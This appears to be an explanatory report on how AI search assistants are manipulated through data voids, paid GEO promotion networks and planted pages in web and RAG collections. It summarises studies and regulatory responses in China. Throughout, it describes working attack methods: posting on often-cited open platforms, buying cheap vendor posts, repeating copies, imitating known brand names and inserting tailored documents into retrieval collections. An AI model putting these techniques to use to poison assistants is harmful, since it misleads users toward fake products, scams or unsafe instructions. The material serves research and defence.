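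ChatGPT and Sonar Pro attached warnings to about a third of the planted content they repeated, and Gemini to 18%. With sceptical questions, the rate rose to 29% for Gemini and 54% for ChatGPT, though the ChatGPT figure is based on only 13 answers. Breaking-news claims got through most often but also drew warnings more often than average, while claims attached to outdated terms drew them less often. A false new meaning may look less suspicious when the term is real and has a history, but the experiment did not test this.

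### What happens when the question contains more of the attacker's words

On the same day as the main run, Guerra and colleagues tested two other versions of the neutral questions. For keyword-primed prompts, they took the two short phrases that best matched each page's overall meaning and had ChatGPT work them into the question. The question about 5G towers, for example, gained the words "relocation" and "development". These prompts imitate questions from a user who has absorbed more of the attacker's story.

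Planted pages then appeared in 39% of the answers, up from 31%. The rate rose for all three assistants, most for ChatGPT, from 29% to 39%. This makes sense if the extra words end up in the assistant's search query, because they came from the planted page and so match it closely.

For open-minded prompts, the researchers added that the topic was emerging and asked the assistant to look for newer discussions first. The overall rate rose to 34%, with a small increase for Gemini and Sonar Pro and none for ChatGPT. The increase is only five more answers out of 168 and could be due to chance.

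In a data void, a more detailed question can get a less reliable answer if the details come from the attacker. Guerra and colleagues advise people checking a story to ask a short, sceptical question and not to invite the assistant to explore more widely.

### Would more pages work better?

Guerra and colleagues planted one page per void. They regard their success rate as a lower bound because an attacker could publish many pages that appear to confirm each other. Research on other systems supports this and suggests where the extra pages would help.

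*Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI systems that carry out long web investigations, describes a benchmark called SafeSearch, which inserted one unreliable website directly into real search results. The highest recorded success rate was 90.5%. The survey also describes work showing that agents often dilute a single page's influence by following up and cross-checking. The attack became much stronger when the attacker could add a coordinated page to the results of every query.

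*False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) simulated searches that each returned ten documents and varied how many were fabricated. The models accepted the false claim 88.1% of the time when one document was fabricated and at least 98.0% of the time when five or more were.

In both of these set-ups the researchers made sure the model saw the false material, whereas in the 56 voids the assistant had to find the planted pages through search. The gap between 31% and these much higher rates suggests that many of Guerra and colleagues' pages failed because the assistant never retrieved them. If so, planting more pages would help an attacker mainly by giving the assistant more chances to find one. The comparison is rough, because the models, claims and measures of success all differ.

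### Users who ask, and users who never would

Every question in the experiment contained the attacker's term or premise. The 31% therefore applies to someone like the parent who has already read about Ulvexa in a forum, not to parents in general.

The experiment did not measure how many people would ask after seeing a forum post or a rumour. If one person in a thousand who saw the rumour asked about it, a 31% success rate would mean the planted page reached about three in every 10,000 of those who saw it, and some of those three might not believe the page.

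### Newer assistants

Ordinary users can no longer access the version of ChatGPT that the researchers tested. According to Tech Dev Notes' *Release notes update (2026-06-12)* (2026), OpenAI retired the GPT-5.2 models from ChatGPT in June 2026, four months before the paper appeared. In October, Moon (2026) reported in *GPT-6 is coming to all tiers of ChatGPT* that GPT-6 was rolling out. The Gemini model was a preview version with no announced shutdown date when Vu_Thanh_Tung asked about one in *Gemini 3 Flash Preview support lifecycle*, a post on a Google developer forum.

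It is hard to guess which way the updates have moved the results. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe a March 2026 model, GPT-5.3 Instant, as giving richer and better-contextualized results from web searches. Better searching could find more reputable pages, or it could find an obscure planted page that an older model would have missed. The same update reduced "unnecessary dead ends" and "caveats", which might mean fewer warnings about thin evidence. However, OpenAI presents the change as an improvement in tone and does not discuss data voids.

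A newer model may still find no reliable sources in a data void, but it can include a warning in its answer, so the warning rate is the result most worth measuring again on current assistants.

### Data voids compared with well-covered topics

The experiment has no comparison group of well-covered topics, so it cannot show how much of the 31% is due to the void. Guerra and colleagues explain that a fair comparison is difficult. Success varies widely from one void to the next, so a set of popular topics would differ from the voids in many ways besides coverage. Planting false claims about something like vaccines would also raise ethical problems.

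One of their pages comes close to such a test. It tied a nonsensical claim about acrylic nails to the Jeffrey Epstein case, which news organizations had covered heavily, and it got into one of nine answers, far below the 49% for breaking news as a whole. But another breaking-news page, about a fictional plastic made from fungus, did equally badly with a much more obscure event, an assembly of the renewable energy agency IRENA, so the acrylic nails page is weak evidence on whether heavy coverage keeps planted claims out.

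Tests on real falsehoods suggest, as expected, that assistants do better when there is more reliable material on a topic. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), journalists and researchers from NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, asked assistants about 30 false narratives from China, Iran and Russia. The assistants did "surprisingly well", and NewsGuard had fact-checks for these narratives, so at least some reliable material existed. In the Podqi study, customers of small brands were the most likely to be shown a scam shop, and small brands presumably have fewer genuine pages about them.

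### From false claims to harmful instructions

The planted pages contained harmless claims and no instructions to run anything. The closest evidence on the kind of attack Diehl described, in which Copilot passes on installation steps, is the result for technology voids. Their odds ratio was 0.60, so they were apparently harder to exploit than the average void.

This result is weak evidence that technology differs from other subjects. If there were no difference, an estimate this far from the average would occur by chance about 1% of the time, but the researchers compared five subjects, which made it more likely that at least one would stand out by chance. They found no reliable difference when they tested all five together. Results for individual claims were also mixed. A claim that phones are returning to infrared for secure file sharing never got through, even on the established site, while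 a claim about the return of BlackBerry-style messaging got into four of nine answers.

If the effect is real, it might be because software companies publish extensive documentation, which gives an assistant something else to retrieve. This would offer only a little protection against malicious instructions, since an odds ratio of 0.60 would lower a 42% chance of success to about 31%. The protection would be weakest where the attacker has invented a product name, as with the Quorvane connector.

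Once an assistant has retrieved a planted page, it may be more or less likely to repeat instructions than claims. The model might detect a dangerous command and leave it out. But an installation step directly answers the user's question, and a harmful one may look normal.

*The Long Con on the Web* (2026) tested instructions on the public web, but with genuine steps. The researchers published help pages for 56 tasks and let a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software, search for help by itself. The agent retrieved the right page in 46 tasks and followed it in 43 of those, or 93%. In the other ten tasks, public pages with similar titles ranked higher, which is how one would expect good coverage to protect an assistant.

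Those steps were safe, so the agent was right to follow them. The result shows how readily an agent takes technical help from an unfamiliar site, but not whether it would have noticed a harmful step. But the assistants in the Podqi study showed little caution about scam shops. Of the answers that included a risky shop, 57% recommended it and only 9% warned the shopper away.

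## What does it cost to place content where assistants look?

In the 56-void experiment, a planted page's chances depended mostly on the site that hosted it. An attacker does not need to own an established site, because many of the sites that assistants cite most often let new users open an account and post. This may take only the time needed to write something. Vendors will also write and post the content for a fee, which was $14 in one test.

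### Popular sources that almost anyone can write for

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai measured this overlap in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, a paper for the 2027 NDSS security conference. In March 2026 they put 120 questions to ten assistants, six of them Chinese. The questions covered product recommendations, technical documentation, news and opinion equally. The answers contained 17,211 citations of 6,356 domains. Grok supplied 36% of them because it gave about 52 links per question. Alibaba's Qwen gave fewer than seven.

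A small number of domains received a large share of the citations. Baidu's assistant Wenxin gave 70.8% of its citations to 20 domains. DeepSeek spread its citations most widely, but its top 20 domains still received 20.5%. On average, any two assistants shared only about six of their top 20 domains.

Some of the concentration is in sites owned by the companies that run the assistants. Baidu's Wenxin gave 24.4% of its citations to Baidu's sites, nearly 14 times the share that other assistants gave them. ByteDance's Doubao and Tencent's Yuanbao also cited their owners' sites far more than other assistants did. The study relied only on outside observation, so its results don't show whether these companies favour their own sites or simply index them better.

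On average, eight of an assistant's ten most-cited domains let ordinary users publish. Ordinary users did not necessarily write the cited pages, since a news portal may carry its own reporting alongside outsiders' posts. In April the researchers tried to open accounts and publish harmless posts on 22 of these platforms. Fifteen had low or medium barriers to both steps, and on 18 of the 22, posts appeared within minutes or without any visible review. The stricter platforms required things such as proof of identity, an existing audience or good standing with other users.

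The researchers call this mismatch a citation–governance gap. One company decides which sites its assistant will present as evidence, and another decides who may write on them. The second company may check a post only against its own rules, without considering that an assistant might later quote it to support an answer.

### A concept, a keyboard and a debate

To test whether ordinary posts reach assistants' answers, the researchers wrote articles about an invented engineering concept called the "Cactus Gravity Protocol", an invented split keyboard, and the real, much-discussed question of whether AI will replace junior programmers within five years. Each article contained markers, such as made-up statistics and the names of imaginary institutes, that had not appeared in the assistants' answers beforehand.

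For each of three topics, they posted one article on each of nine platforms that the assistants already cited, 27 articles in all, and then questioned all ten assistants daily for a week. Of the 1,004 answers, 176 (17.5%) cited at least one of the articles and 75 (7.5%) repeated a marker.

| Topic | Assistants that cited an article | Answers citing an article, after the first citation | Answers repeating a marker, after the first citation |
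|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 8 of 10 | 62.9% | 32.2% |
| Invented keyboard | 3 of 10 | 36.4% | 4.7% |
| Junior programmers | 3 of 10 | 18.8% | 3.5% |

The percentages in the table leave out many failures. For each assistant and topic, the researchers started counting on the first day the assistant cited one of the articles, so they excluded earlier answers and any assistant that never cited an article on that topic. The 62.9% therefore measures how regularly an assistant cites the articles after its first citation, not the chance that a new post will be cited.

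Of the 176 answers that cited an article, 129 were about the invented concept, 31 about the keyboard and 16 about programmers. If each topic accounted for a third of the 1,004 answers, the assistants cited the articles in about 38% of answers on the concept, 9% on the keyboard and 5% on programmers. By this rough estimate, the citation rate for the concept was eight times the rate for programmers. The difference looks only about threefold in the table, which leaves out the answers that cited no article.

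This is what one would expect if scarcity helps a planted page, because the articles on programmers had to compete with years of genuine discussion. But the keyboard, which was as fictitious as the concept, did much worse. The questions about it were ones a shopper would ask about what suits a certain use, how it compares with rivals and whether to buy it. Plenty of pages about real keyboards answer those questions, so an invented name may be less of an advantage when the rest of the question matches a crowded subject. The researchers do not claim to have isolated scarcity as the cause. They had one topic of each kind, and the topics also differed in subject and in the kind of question asked.

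They then tried ten more inventions, including a snack shop, a television show and a theme park, with three posts on each. The assistants cited the posts in 32.4% of 2,100 answers and repeated markers in 28.8%. This citation rate is close to the 31% in the 56-void experiment, although the two experiments used different assistants, numbers of pages and counting methods. Results again varied widely by topic, from 58% for a photography project to zero for a scented storage box, whose name the assistants apparently misread or rewrote. The posts also worked for some products, with about 22% each for an invented smart-home device and an invented toy.

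DeepSeek cited none of the articles in either test.

### One good site against forty posts

The researchers also compared sites directly by writing pairs of matching articles about five remote travel destinations. They put one article from each pair on a platform that assistants often cited and the other on a site that assistants rarely or never cited. The often-cited platform produced the first citation or marker in all five pairs. The best result for a rarely cited site came after 20 posts. Forty posts on a blog that the researchers hosted themselves had produced nothing after a week, much like the unreported new sites in the 56-void experiment.

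Posting more articles on a single often-cited platform brought more citations, but with diminishing returns. One article brought 24 citations, and 20 articles brought 128, about five times as many. Each set of articles covered a different invented product, so some of the increase may be due to the products.

Assistants can keep citing a post after it is deleted. The researchers took down the 27 original articles after 11 days and kept asking questions for four more days. Citations fell, but Doubao continued to cite the deleted articles about the invented concept throughout those four days, perhaps from stored copies.

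### What $14 bought

The researchers found 13 companies that advertised GEO or closely related services. English-language offers ranged from $29 to $2,500 a month, while Chinese offers started at $280 a year. These are advertised prices, and the results the companies claim are self-reported.

One vendor charged $14 to publicize an imaging technique that the researchers had made up. Within 28 minutes of payment, it had put 13 posts on five sites, at about a dollar a post. It used accounts that had previously published about unrelated lines of business. An hour later, Doubao cited one of the posts and repeated the made-up terms, which no assistant had produced before the purchase.

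This was a single purchase on a subject with no competition. It shows that someone can pay to get a false claim into an assistant's answer in under 90 minutes, but not how often vendors succeed or what they would need to charge for a subject with more competition.

### Following the vendors' accounts

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) began a much larger measurement, reported in *GEOHUNTER*, with a similar purchase. They ordered two articles about a fictitious company from a GEO vendor and noted which accounts published them. They then looked up the other clients those accounts promoted, searched for the clients' names to find more accounts, and repeated the process on three Chinese platforms, Bilibili, Baijiahao and 360kuai.

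The researchers counted an account as part of the network if it was still active in 2025 or later and met at least one of three criteria: it promoted several clients, shared copied titles with another account for the same client, or posted about a client within a day of at least two other accounts. They found 3,755 such accounts and analyzed 1,985 of them, which had published 466,357 articles that looked like paid promotion.

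Only the two articles that Tang and colleagues ordered are certainly paid. Software labelled the others, mainly from the wording of their titles. A human checker agreed with the software on 89% of a sample of 153 articles, but after correcting for chance agreement the score was a moderate 0.52, where 1 would be perfect. The test of the rule for accounts was also weak, because the sample included only seven ordinary accounts, and the rule wrongly admitted five of them. On the other hand, the search missed many accounts, and the researchers estimate that it found about two thirds of those within its reach on Bilibili.

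The network mostly promotes ordinary products and services. Among its lesser-known clients, consumer goods account for 36% of the articles, health products for 17% and financial services for 14%. The typical account on Bilibili has nine followers, so hardly anyone reads the articles where they first appear; they are meant for search engines and assistants. Accounts post the same title on different platforms, often within an hour. The most common format is a ranked list with the client at the top. Such lists grew from 16% of the articles on the main Bilibili accounts in 2024 to 57% in 2025.

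### How many cited pages came from the network?

In October 2026 the researchers put ten shoppers' questions to nine assistants, up to three times each. Nine of the questions were about kinds of products that the network's clients sell, such as liver pills, road bikes and face masks. In answering those nine, the assistants cited 1,580 different pages that the researchers could still open. The researchers counted the network's share of those pages in three ways, each including everything in the one before.

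| Level | What counts | Share of cited pages |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | A network account is the page's author | 4.5% |
| Extended | Also pages whose title matches a network article about the same client, or whose byline names a network account | 7.2% |
| Broad | Also any page that names the client the question was about | 20% |

If a network account praises a client's bicycle on Baijiahao and an assistant cites that article, the citation counts at the strict level. If the assistant cites a news portal's copy of the article, the citation counts at the extended level. A citation of an independent magazine's review of the same bicycle counts only at the broad level, although nobody may have paid for the review. The strict figure is too low because it misses copies, and the broad figure is too high because it includes genuine journalism. Removing real news outlets and mistaken matches lowers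 the strict and extended figures to 3.9% and 5.8%.

Individual assistants differed widely from these averages. Network accounts wrote 18% of the pages that Wenxin cited, and Wenxin cited about 60 of the roughly 70 pages counted at the strict level. It drew heavily on Baijiahao, which Baidu owns. ChatGPT cited no pages that counted at the strict or extended level, so the finding that all nine assistants cited the network holds only at the broad level, where ChatGPT's share was 16%. The researchers tested ChatGPT and Gemini through programming interfaces, using older models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash), so consumers may get different answers.

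### Did the articles get the clients recommended?

The researchers asked eight assistants separate questions about 14 clients with long-running campaigns. Of the 334 answers, 52% named the client and 68% named a leading brand in the same category. For little-known brands, 52% looks like an excellent return on cheap articles.

But these naming rates do not show that the articles caused the recommendations. Nobody recorded how often the assistants named these brands before the campaigns began or compared them with similar brands that bought no articles. A brand that sells well may attract genuine reviews and also have money to spend on promotion. In the earlier set of questions, answers named the client 59% of the time when they cited a page that mentioned it and 15% of the time otherwise, but some of those pages may have been independent.

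Clients with more articles did not do better, either among the 14 or in a separate test of 40 other clients. Perhaps the articles have little effect, or perhaps brands that assistants already recommend buy fewer articles, which would hide a real effect. The category mattered far more. Assistants named the client in at least 79% of answers in five categories and in at most 17% in four others.

With only 14 questions, even the gap between 52% and 68% is uncertain. After the researchers accounted for repeated answers to the same question, the data were compatible with clients doing anywhere from 37 percentage points worse than the leaders to seven points better. Settling the matter would take an experiment that ran campaigns for only some brands, chosen at random. The Fudan tests come closer to showing cause because their markers did not exist until the researchers published them.

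### Does manipulation need a data void?

Thousands of pages cover liver pills and road bikes, yet assistants still cited the network's articles about them. A vendor can evidently get pages cited without a data void, but a void changes how much work this takes and how much control the vendor has over the answer.

For example, 188 accounts have published 1,185 articles since June 2024 about one of the network's clients, a bicycle maker that the researchers do not name. Many of the articles describe a hierarchy of "one king and four queens" among bicycle brands, with the client as king. Wenxin repeated the hierarchy in two of its three answers about road bikes, and Gemini repeated it from a network article. Google's AI Overviews named an established rival as king and attributed the client's claim to commercial promotion. The assistants still disagreed about which brand was king after two years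 of articles, whereas three posts about an invented snack shop were enough for the assistants to cite them in half of their answers.

Good sources also limited what the network could hide. The network had published articles defending a stock-advice company, but assistants still mentioned a penalty from the company's regulator in 19 of 25 answers about whether it was reliable.

Golebiewski and boyd's definition of a data void also covers searches where the material is plentiful but "deeply problematic". Some product categories may fit that description, with many pages but very few written by people with nothing to sell. Of the cited pages at the broad level, 86% had the title of a ranked list or buyer's guide, as did 49% of the other cited pages. Such a page may be honest, but an assistant can read ten of them without finding one independent test of the product. When asked which GEO vendors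 are good, the assistants named at least one that advertises through the network in 21 of 25 answers.

### China's response

On 15 March 2026, the annual consumer-rights programme of China's state broadcaster, CCTV, showed how the trade works, featuring an industry insider who had made up a fitness wristband called the Apollo-9. Caixin Global's *How Gamed AI Answers Can Lead Investors Astray* (2026) describes how he used special software to produce more than ten fake articles about it, and within days two AI models ranked it highly. According to The Star's *When ‘poisoned’ AI chatbots recommend fake products to Chinese consumers* (2026), people who asked a chatbot which smart wristband to buy were told about a model with "quantum-entanglement sensors". Many real wristbands were already on the market, so the demonstration supports the view that manipulation can work without a complete data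 void. The insider staged it for CCTV's reporters, according to China Media Project's *AI Poisoning* (2026), so it doesn't show how often such attempts fail.

China's Advertising Law already requires that people be able to recognize advertising as such, and a 2024 enforcement guide applies this to online content that promotes goods without a label. Tang and colleagues read these rules to mean that an unlabelled paid article is covert advertising even if everything in it is true.

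Chen and Zhu (2026), competition-law specialists at Nankai University, explain in *厘清GEO“优化”与“投毒”边界* that a company may publish true, checkable information in the hope that assistants will recommend it. Invented rankings, scores and expert reviews fall under existing rules on false advertising and unfair competition, and the authorities may not have to show that an assistant cited such material or that it fooled a customer.

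Harder cases involve statements that are individually true but chosen and repeated to mislead. Proving that a vendor unlawfully disrupted an assistant is also difficult, because an assistant can cite a false page while working normally. Since answers vary, Chen and Zhu say one bad answer is not enough evidence, and recommend repeated tests over time alongside records of what the vendor published. They would hold a client mainly responsible for fabrications it ordered or knowingly allowed, though a vendor that knowingly took part could also be liable. AI companies would not be automatically responsible for every page they cite, or automatically excused.

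The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, announced a four-month campaign against the misuse of AI on 30 April 2026. An English version of its notice, GMT8 Press' *The Cyberspace Administration of China deploys the special action*, lists malicious marketing through GEO as a form of "AI data poisoning", alongside tampering with training data and forging authoritative data. The Chinese term is broader than training data poisoning and includes planted pages. The regulator also criticizes AI services that fail to cross-check the sources they cite, warn users about risks or mark their reference links. The Ministry of State Security went further and treated the GEO trade as a national security problem, warning in Huanqiu's *污染数据、操控榜单 你信任的AI可能已被“投毒”!* that foreign forces could exploit it.

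The campaign's published totals don't separate GEO from everything else. In the first phase, which covered data poisoning, officials dealt with more than 14,000 AI products and 26,000 accounts, according to iFeng's *中央网信办专项行动* (2026). They also removed over 1,300 AI-related goods from sale. The second phase focused on issues such as false information and impersonation, and Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reports action against more than 49,000 accounts.

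The trade continued after the broadcast, which had made more people aware of it, Beijing Youth Daily's *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026) found in June. Some vendors had stopped offering to influence AI answers and now talked about "source management" or improving the accuracy of a brand's image in AI models.

The network that Tang and colleagues mapped also adapted. The number of its main Bilibili accounts posting each month did not fall after the broadcast, but the share of their articles that were ranked lists, the format the programme had used as its example, fell from 50% in December 2025 to 18% in September 2026. The bicycle maker's campaign kept publishing ranked lists until the first days of September, then abruptly switched most of its new articles to other forms, mainly supposed corrections that called rankings or AI answers misleading and then presented the brand's "real" standing.

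The switch coincided with the regulator's second-phase bulletin of 2 September. Tang and colleagues say the bulletin named GEO marketing, but the text in Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026) lists seven kinds of case and does not mention GEO. This makes a connection between the switch and the bulletin less likely, and the researchers say their data cannot establish one.

China now also has voluntary GEO standards that cover contracts, pricing, manipulation and how vendors measure visibility, according to Pentzek (2026), in *China Wrote The First GEO Rulebook After A TV Scandal*. Chen and Zhu want better records first. If clients and vendors logged what they published, where and when, and platforms and AI companies kept what records they could of where content came from, investigators could trace a false answer to whoever paid for it.

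## Why do models believe the pages they retrieve?

In the tests so far, assistants have repeated claims from new websites, from posts that anyone could have written and from articles that vendors sell for about a dollar each. Here, a model "believes" a page if it presents the page's claims as true in its answer. RAG encourages this because it is designed to have the model answer from retrieved documents instead of from memory, which may be out of date.

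Training can strengthen a model's tendency to believe the pages it retrieves. *Evidence-Based Credit Assignment for Search-Augmented Language Models* (2026) describes a method for training search agents that rates each retrieved document by how probable it makes the correct answer. The calculation uses only the question and the document's first 1,024 characters, so a document that supports the known answer rates highly no matter who published it. This is sensible as long as documents that fit the question are usually true, but it probably gives a model little practice in rejecting false documents that fit the question.

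A model may also receive less of a page than a human visitor sees. Software often extracts the text and discards the layout, and some systems drop the web address and date too. A parent on the Ulvexa seller's website might notice a shopping basket beside the safety advice, while the model may receive only the advice.

In a data void, no other retrieved page contradicts the planted one, and the model learned nothing about the subject in training. Experiments with conflicting evidence show how much difference a contradiction would make.

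### Does relevance outweigh credibility?

In an early study of this question, *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) collected contentious yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and real web paragraphs arguing each side. They gave a model one paragraph from each side and had it answer using only those texts. A paragraph's win rate was the share of its pairings in which the model's answer agreed with it. For one Llama 2 model, the collection contained 238 questions and 2,208 paragraphs.

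They then edited the paragraphs and measured the win rates again. Adding scientific references, extra information or a more objective tone made little difference or lowered the win rate. Small edits that made a paragraph more obviously about the question raised its win rate substantially. In every model except GPT-4, a paragraph's similarity to the question also strongly predicted whether it won.

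These models are now several generations old, and they saw no web addresses, dates or page headings. Wan and colleagues therefore showed that signs of careful writing counted for little, but they did not test whether a model would ignore a publisher's reputation if it knew who the publisher was. A planted page in a data void already has the advantage they found, relevance to the question, because the attacker wrote it to answer that question. This may be why evidence-like features did not help the pages in the 56-void experiment.

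In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open-weight models two tables about a fictional person, place or product that disagreed on one detail, such as a nationality. Each table was labelled with an invented source: a government agency, a newspaper, a social media user or a private individual. They then measured how much the labels shifted the probability of each answer. Eleven of the 13 models favoured both kinds of institution over both kinds of individual. Government agencies ranked first overall, followed by newspapers.

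When the social media user's table appeared twice, the ranking reversed and all 13 models favoured it over the government's, with an average shift of about 30 percentage points. The second copy came from the same user, so it added no evidence. When a single table named two users who agreed, the shift was only about 6 points and the models still favoured the government's version. Repeating the text therefore swayed the models much more than adding a second source. Telling the models to weigh credibility and disregard repetition reduced the effect but usually did not restore the original ranking.

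This would help an attacker who publishes copies of one article on several platforms, as the GEO network in China does, if the assistant retrieves more than one copy and does not remove duplicates. It also means that an assistant may favor two copies of a falsehood over one official correction.

The models seldom chose "Can't be answered" when Schuster and colleagues added it as an option. Eight of the 13 gave it an average probability below 10% on unlabelled tables, although nothing in the tables could settle the question. The tests required the models to pick an option without step-by-step reasoning, so an assistant writing a full answer might express more doubt.

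### What happens when a page contradicts the model's training?

A false page about a familiar fact has to overcome what the model already learned. In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) took trivia questions that a model answered correctly and added a note saying that a verified source gave a particular wrong answer. In seven of eight models, the note changed 45% to 88% of the correct answers to that wrong answer. The eighth, Gemini 3.1 Pro, showed no increase in wrong answers.

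Much of the effect came from the claim of authority. Every note named the same wrong answer, but in the five open-weight models, a hedged suggestion changed the fewest answers and a "verified" source changed the most. In most models, a user who claimed to be an expert also had less influence than the supposed source.

Kumar and Chopra examined the internal activity of the open-weight models to test whether deferring to a source and agreeing with a user are the same behaviour. They averaged a model's activity on questions with a wrong source's note, then subtracted the average for questions without one. Removing the resulting pattern while the model ran cut agreement with the wrong source by 64 to 78 percentage points in three models. Removing the corresponding pattern for a wrong user cut agreement with the source by 11 points at most. Developers who train a model not to flatter its users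 may therefore leave its deference to sources largely intact.

Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026) found a similar result with medical questions. In *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, they attributed wrong hints to people with different levels of expertise. Three small models followed the hints more often as the claimed expertise rose, and step-by-step reasoning only partly reversed the effect.

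A one-line note that names an answer is much cruder than a web page, and none of these tests involved a live search. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) found that contrary evidence tended to leave models with low confidence instead of leading them to adopt the new answer. Gemini's result also shows that models do not always defer strongly to a claimed source.

A data void removes most of this obstacle, because the model has learned no correct answer that would conflict with the page. It may still be less likely to accept odd claims in general. In the 56-void experiment, ChatGPT usually denied the claims before the researchers published their pages, but it did so because it found no support for them, and a planted page provides that support.

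### Do official claims and familiar names sway the model?

Many assistants see where a page comes from, and this affects what they choose. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) had 12 models search the web for products, hotels and academic papers. Each search returned up to ten results with a title, some text and a web address. Among results that met the same requirements and appeared in the same position, every model favoured some websites and avoided others.

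These preferences could outweigh the user's request. The researchers looked at pairs of results in which one met one fewer requirement than the other, and counted only the cases where the model chose exactly one of the two. When the worse result came from a favoured site and the better one from a site the model tended to avoid, the typical model chose the worse result 68% of the time. When the sites were swapped, it chose the worse result 2% of the time.

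Song and colleagues swapped the source labels on results but kept the titles and descriptions, to isolate the effect of the source's name. Models chose the same product more often under a favoured shop's label, by 19 to 65 percentage points depending on the model. The effect was smaller for hotels and papers. In a related test, most of the influence came from the web address, and restoring shop names in the text added little.

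The models relied more on a shop's name when information was missing. When a shopper set a price limit and a listing gave no price, some models reasoned that a favoured shop is usually cheap. Adding the same suitable price to both listings reduced the favoured shop's advantage by 3 to 28 points in all five models tested. Pages in a data void often omit such details, so a familiar name may influence models more there, though the experiment did not test data voids.

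A model can pick up such a shortcut during training. The researchers invented pairs of shops and trained three small models on choices in which one shop's label appeared on the better product 80% of the time. When the two products were equally good, the models chose that shop about half the time before training and 70% to 75% of the time afterwards. A preference for reputable sites could arise in the same way, because their pages tend to be better. *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (2026) suggests that people treat citations as a shortcut to the truth, and that models may have learned this from human writing.

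The same pattern appears in news. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) gave models three articles on each of 3,855 events, from outlets on the left, centre and right of American politics. Swapping the outlets' names noticeably changed which articles the models selected. Telling the models not to favour any outlet did little, and sometimes made the imbalance worse.

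A bias towards known names can protect users when a real official page is among the results. In a data void there may be no such page, and an attacker can take advantage of the bias. One way is to post on a well-known site, which may partly explain why planted pages did so much better on the established site in the 56-void experiment. Another is to imitate a known name. Khan and colleagues found that models generally treat an organization's name, web address and social media accounts alike if they look similar, and warn that impersonators could exploit this, though they did not test any impersonation attacks. For the imaginary Quorvane connector, putting "Azure" in a page's address or title might be enough to make the page look like Microsoft's.

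### How can a few documents fix an answer in a closed collection?

Many companies have assistants that search an internal collection, such as manuals or support articles, instead of the whole web. PoisonedRAG, by Zou and colleagues, was the first systematic attack on such systems, according to *Architecture Matters* (2026). The attacker picks a question and a false answer, then adds documents that closely match the question and support the answer. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) reports that as few as five documents produced the attacker's answer more than 90% of the time.

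An attacker needs only a few documents because the model never reads the whole collection. The retriever, the part of the system that searches, ranks the documents by how well they match the question and passes only the top few to the model. If it passes on five, and the attacker's five documents match best, the model sees none of the legitimate documents, even if there are thousands. This has the same effect on the model as a data void.

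The attack assumes more access than a web publisher has. The same survey describes an attacker who can write to the collection, and *ShieldRAG* (2026) assumes one who can also inspect it and understands how the system retrieves documents and generates answers. With this access, the probability that a planted page is indexed, the first in the chain, is 1, and retrieval is much easier. A web publisher has to wait for a search engine to index the page, cannot see how the engine ranks pages and does not know exactly which queries an assistant will send. An internal wiki that hundreds of people can edit comes closer to PoisonedRAG's conditions.

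Planted documents can be much more effective when they are adapted to the collection they target. In a preliminary case study on 156,000 documents from a network security company, *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) found that planted documents written without regard to the collection never succeeded, while those adapted to it always reached first or second place in the search results.

Resistance to attack also depends on the model. *Architecture Matters* cites a benchmark of 13 attacks and seven defences in which systems based on Anthropic's Claude models resisted much better than the others. The 90% figure for PoisonedRAG therefore applies to particular systems under conditions that favour the attacker, and we can infer little from it about how often a web page would succeed.

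### Do research agents check what they find?

An agent that searches many times has a chance to notice a false document and look for confirmation. Salesforce's *Poisoning the Well* tested this with OpenAI's open-weight models gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B on 641 difficult questions from BrowseComp. For each question, the researchers chose a wrong answer that another model had given and generated a document to support it.

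The first test put the document directly into the agent's search results. The agent gave the planted answer about 80% of the time, and its accuracy fell almost to zero. Whether the document appeared in the first search or the fifth made little difference, although the larger model recovered slightly more often when the document appeared late.

The agents also searched less and reported more confidence after reading the document. They switched from looking for an answer to checking the one in the document, and often gave that answer even when they found nothing to support it. Because a planted document can raise an assistant's stated confidence, that confidence is a poor warning sign.

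One of Salesforce's sample documents says that Google bought Instagram, then describes how Instagram became central to Facebook's advertising. A careful human reader would probably notice the contradiction, but the document appears to meet every condition in the question and gives an answer.

In a second, more realistic test, Salesforce mixed one planted document per question into a local collection of more than 100,000 clean ones and left the agent to find them. The larger model gave the planted answer 22.9% of the time, and its accuracy fell from 21.9% to 9.0%. If the planted documents were as persuasive here as when the researchers inserted them, the agent found them for roughly 29% of the questions (0.229 ÷ 0.8). It would then have avoided the planted answer largely because it failed to retrieve the document, and rarely because it doubted the document.

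Those documents matched every detail of a question, which an attacker would rarely know in advance. In another version, the researchers wrote three documents per question, each about a single fact from the question. The attack still succeeded 18.5% of the time against the larger model, so an attacker may need to know only what subjects people will ask about.

BrowseComp questions are unusually hard. Even with clean documents, the larger model answered only about a fifth of them correctly, so in most cases it had no good answer of its own to compare with the planted one. That resembles a data void, but it makes the results a poor guide to everyday questions. The search tool was also simpler than a commercial search engine because it matched keywords in a local collection.

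Models differ in how easily a planted page misleads them. In the *SafeSearch* benchmark, planted pages misled the most vulnerable of 17 models 90.5% of the time in one set-up. Reminding models to be careful did not reliably help.

### How can AI search be safer than ordinary search and still pass on malicious sites?

Luo, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Unsafe LLM-Based Search*, tested seven assistants, including ChatGPT Search, Perplexity, Copilot and Grok. They turned the subject of each of 100 known malicious websites into a list of keywords and a natural question. Most subjects were ordinary, such as popular software, streaming services and cryptocurrency exchanges. Across the assistants, 47% of responses included a malicious link somewhere and 34% cited one in the answer itself.

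Assistants did not always cite the risky links they retrieved. On the keyword searches, ChatGPT Search found about three risky links per query, more than most other assistants, but cited only 13.2% of them. Perplexity cited 70.7% of the risky links it found. ByteDance's Doubao cited a similar share but attached a warning to most of those links.

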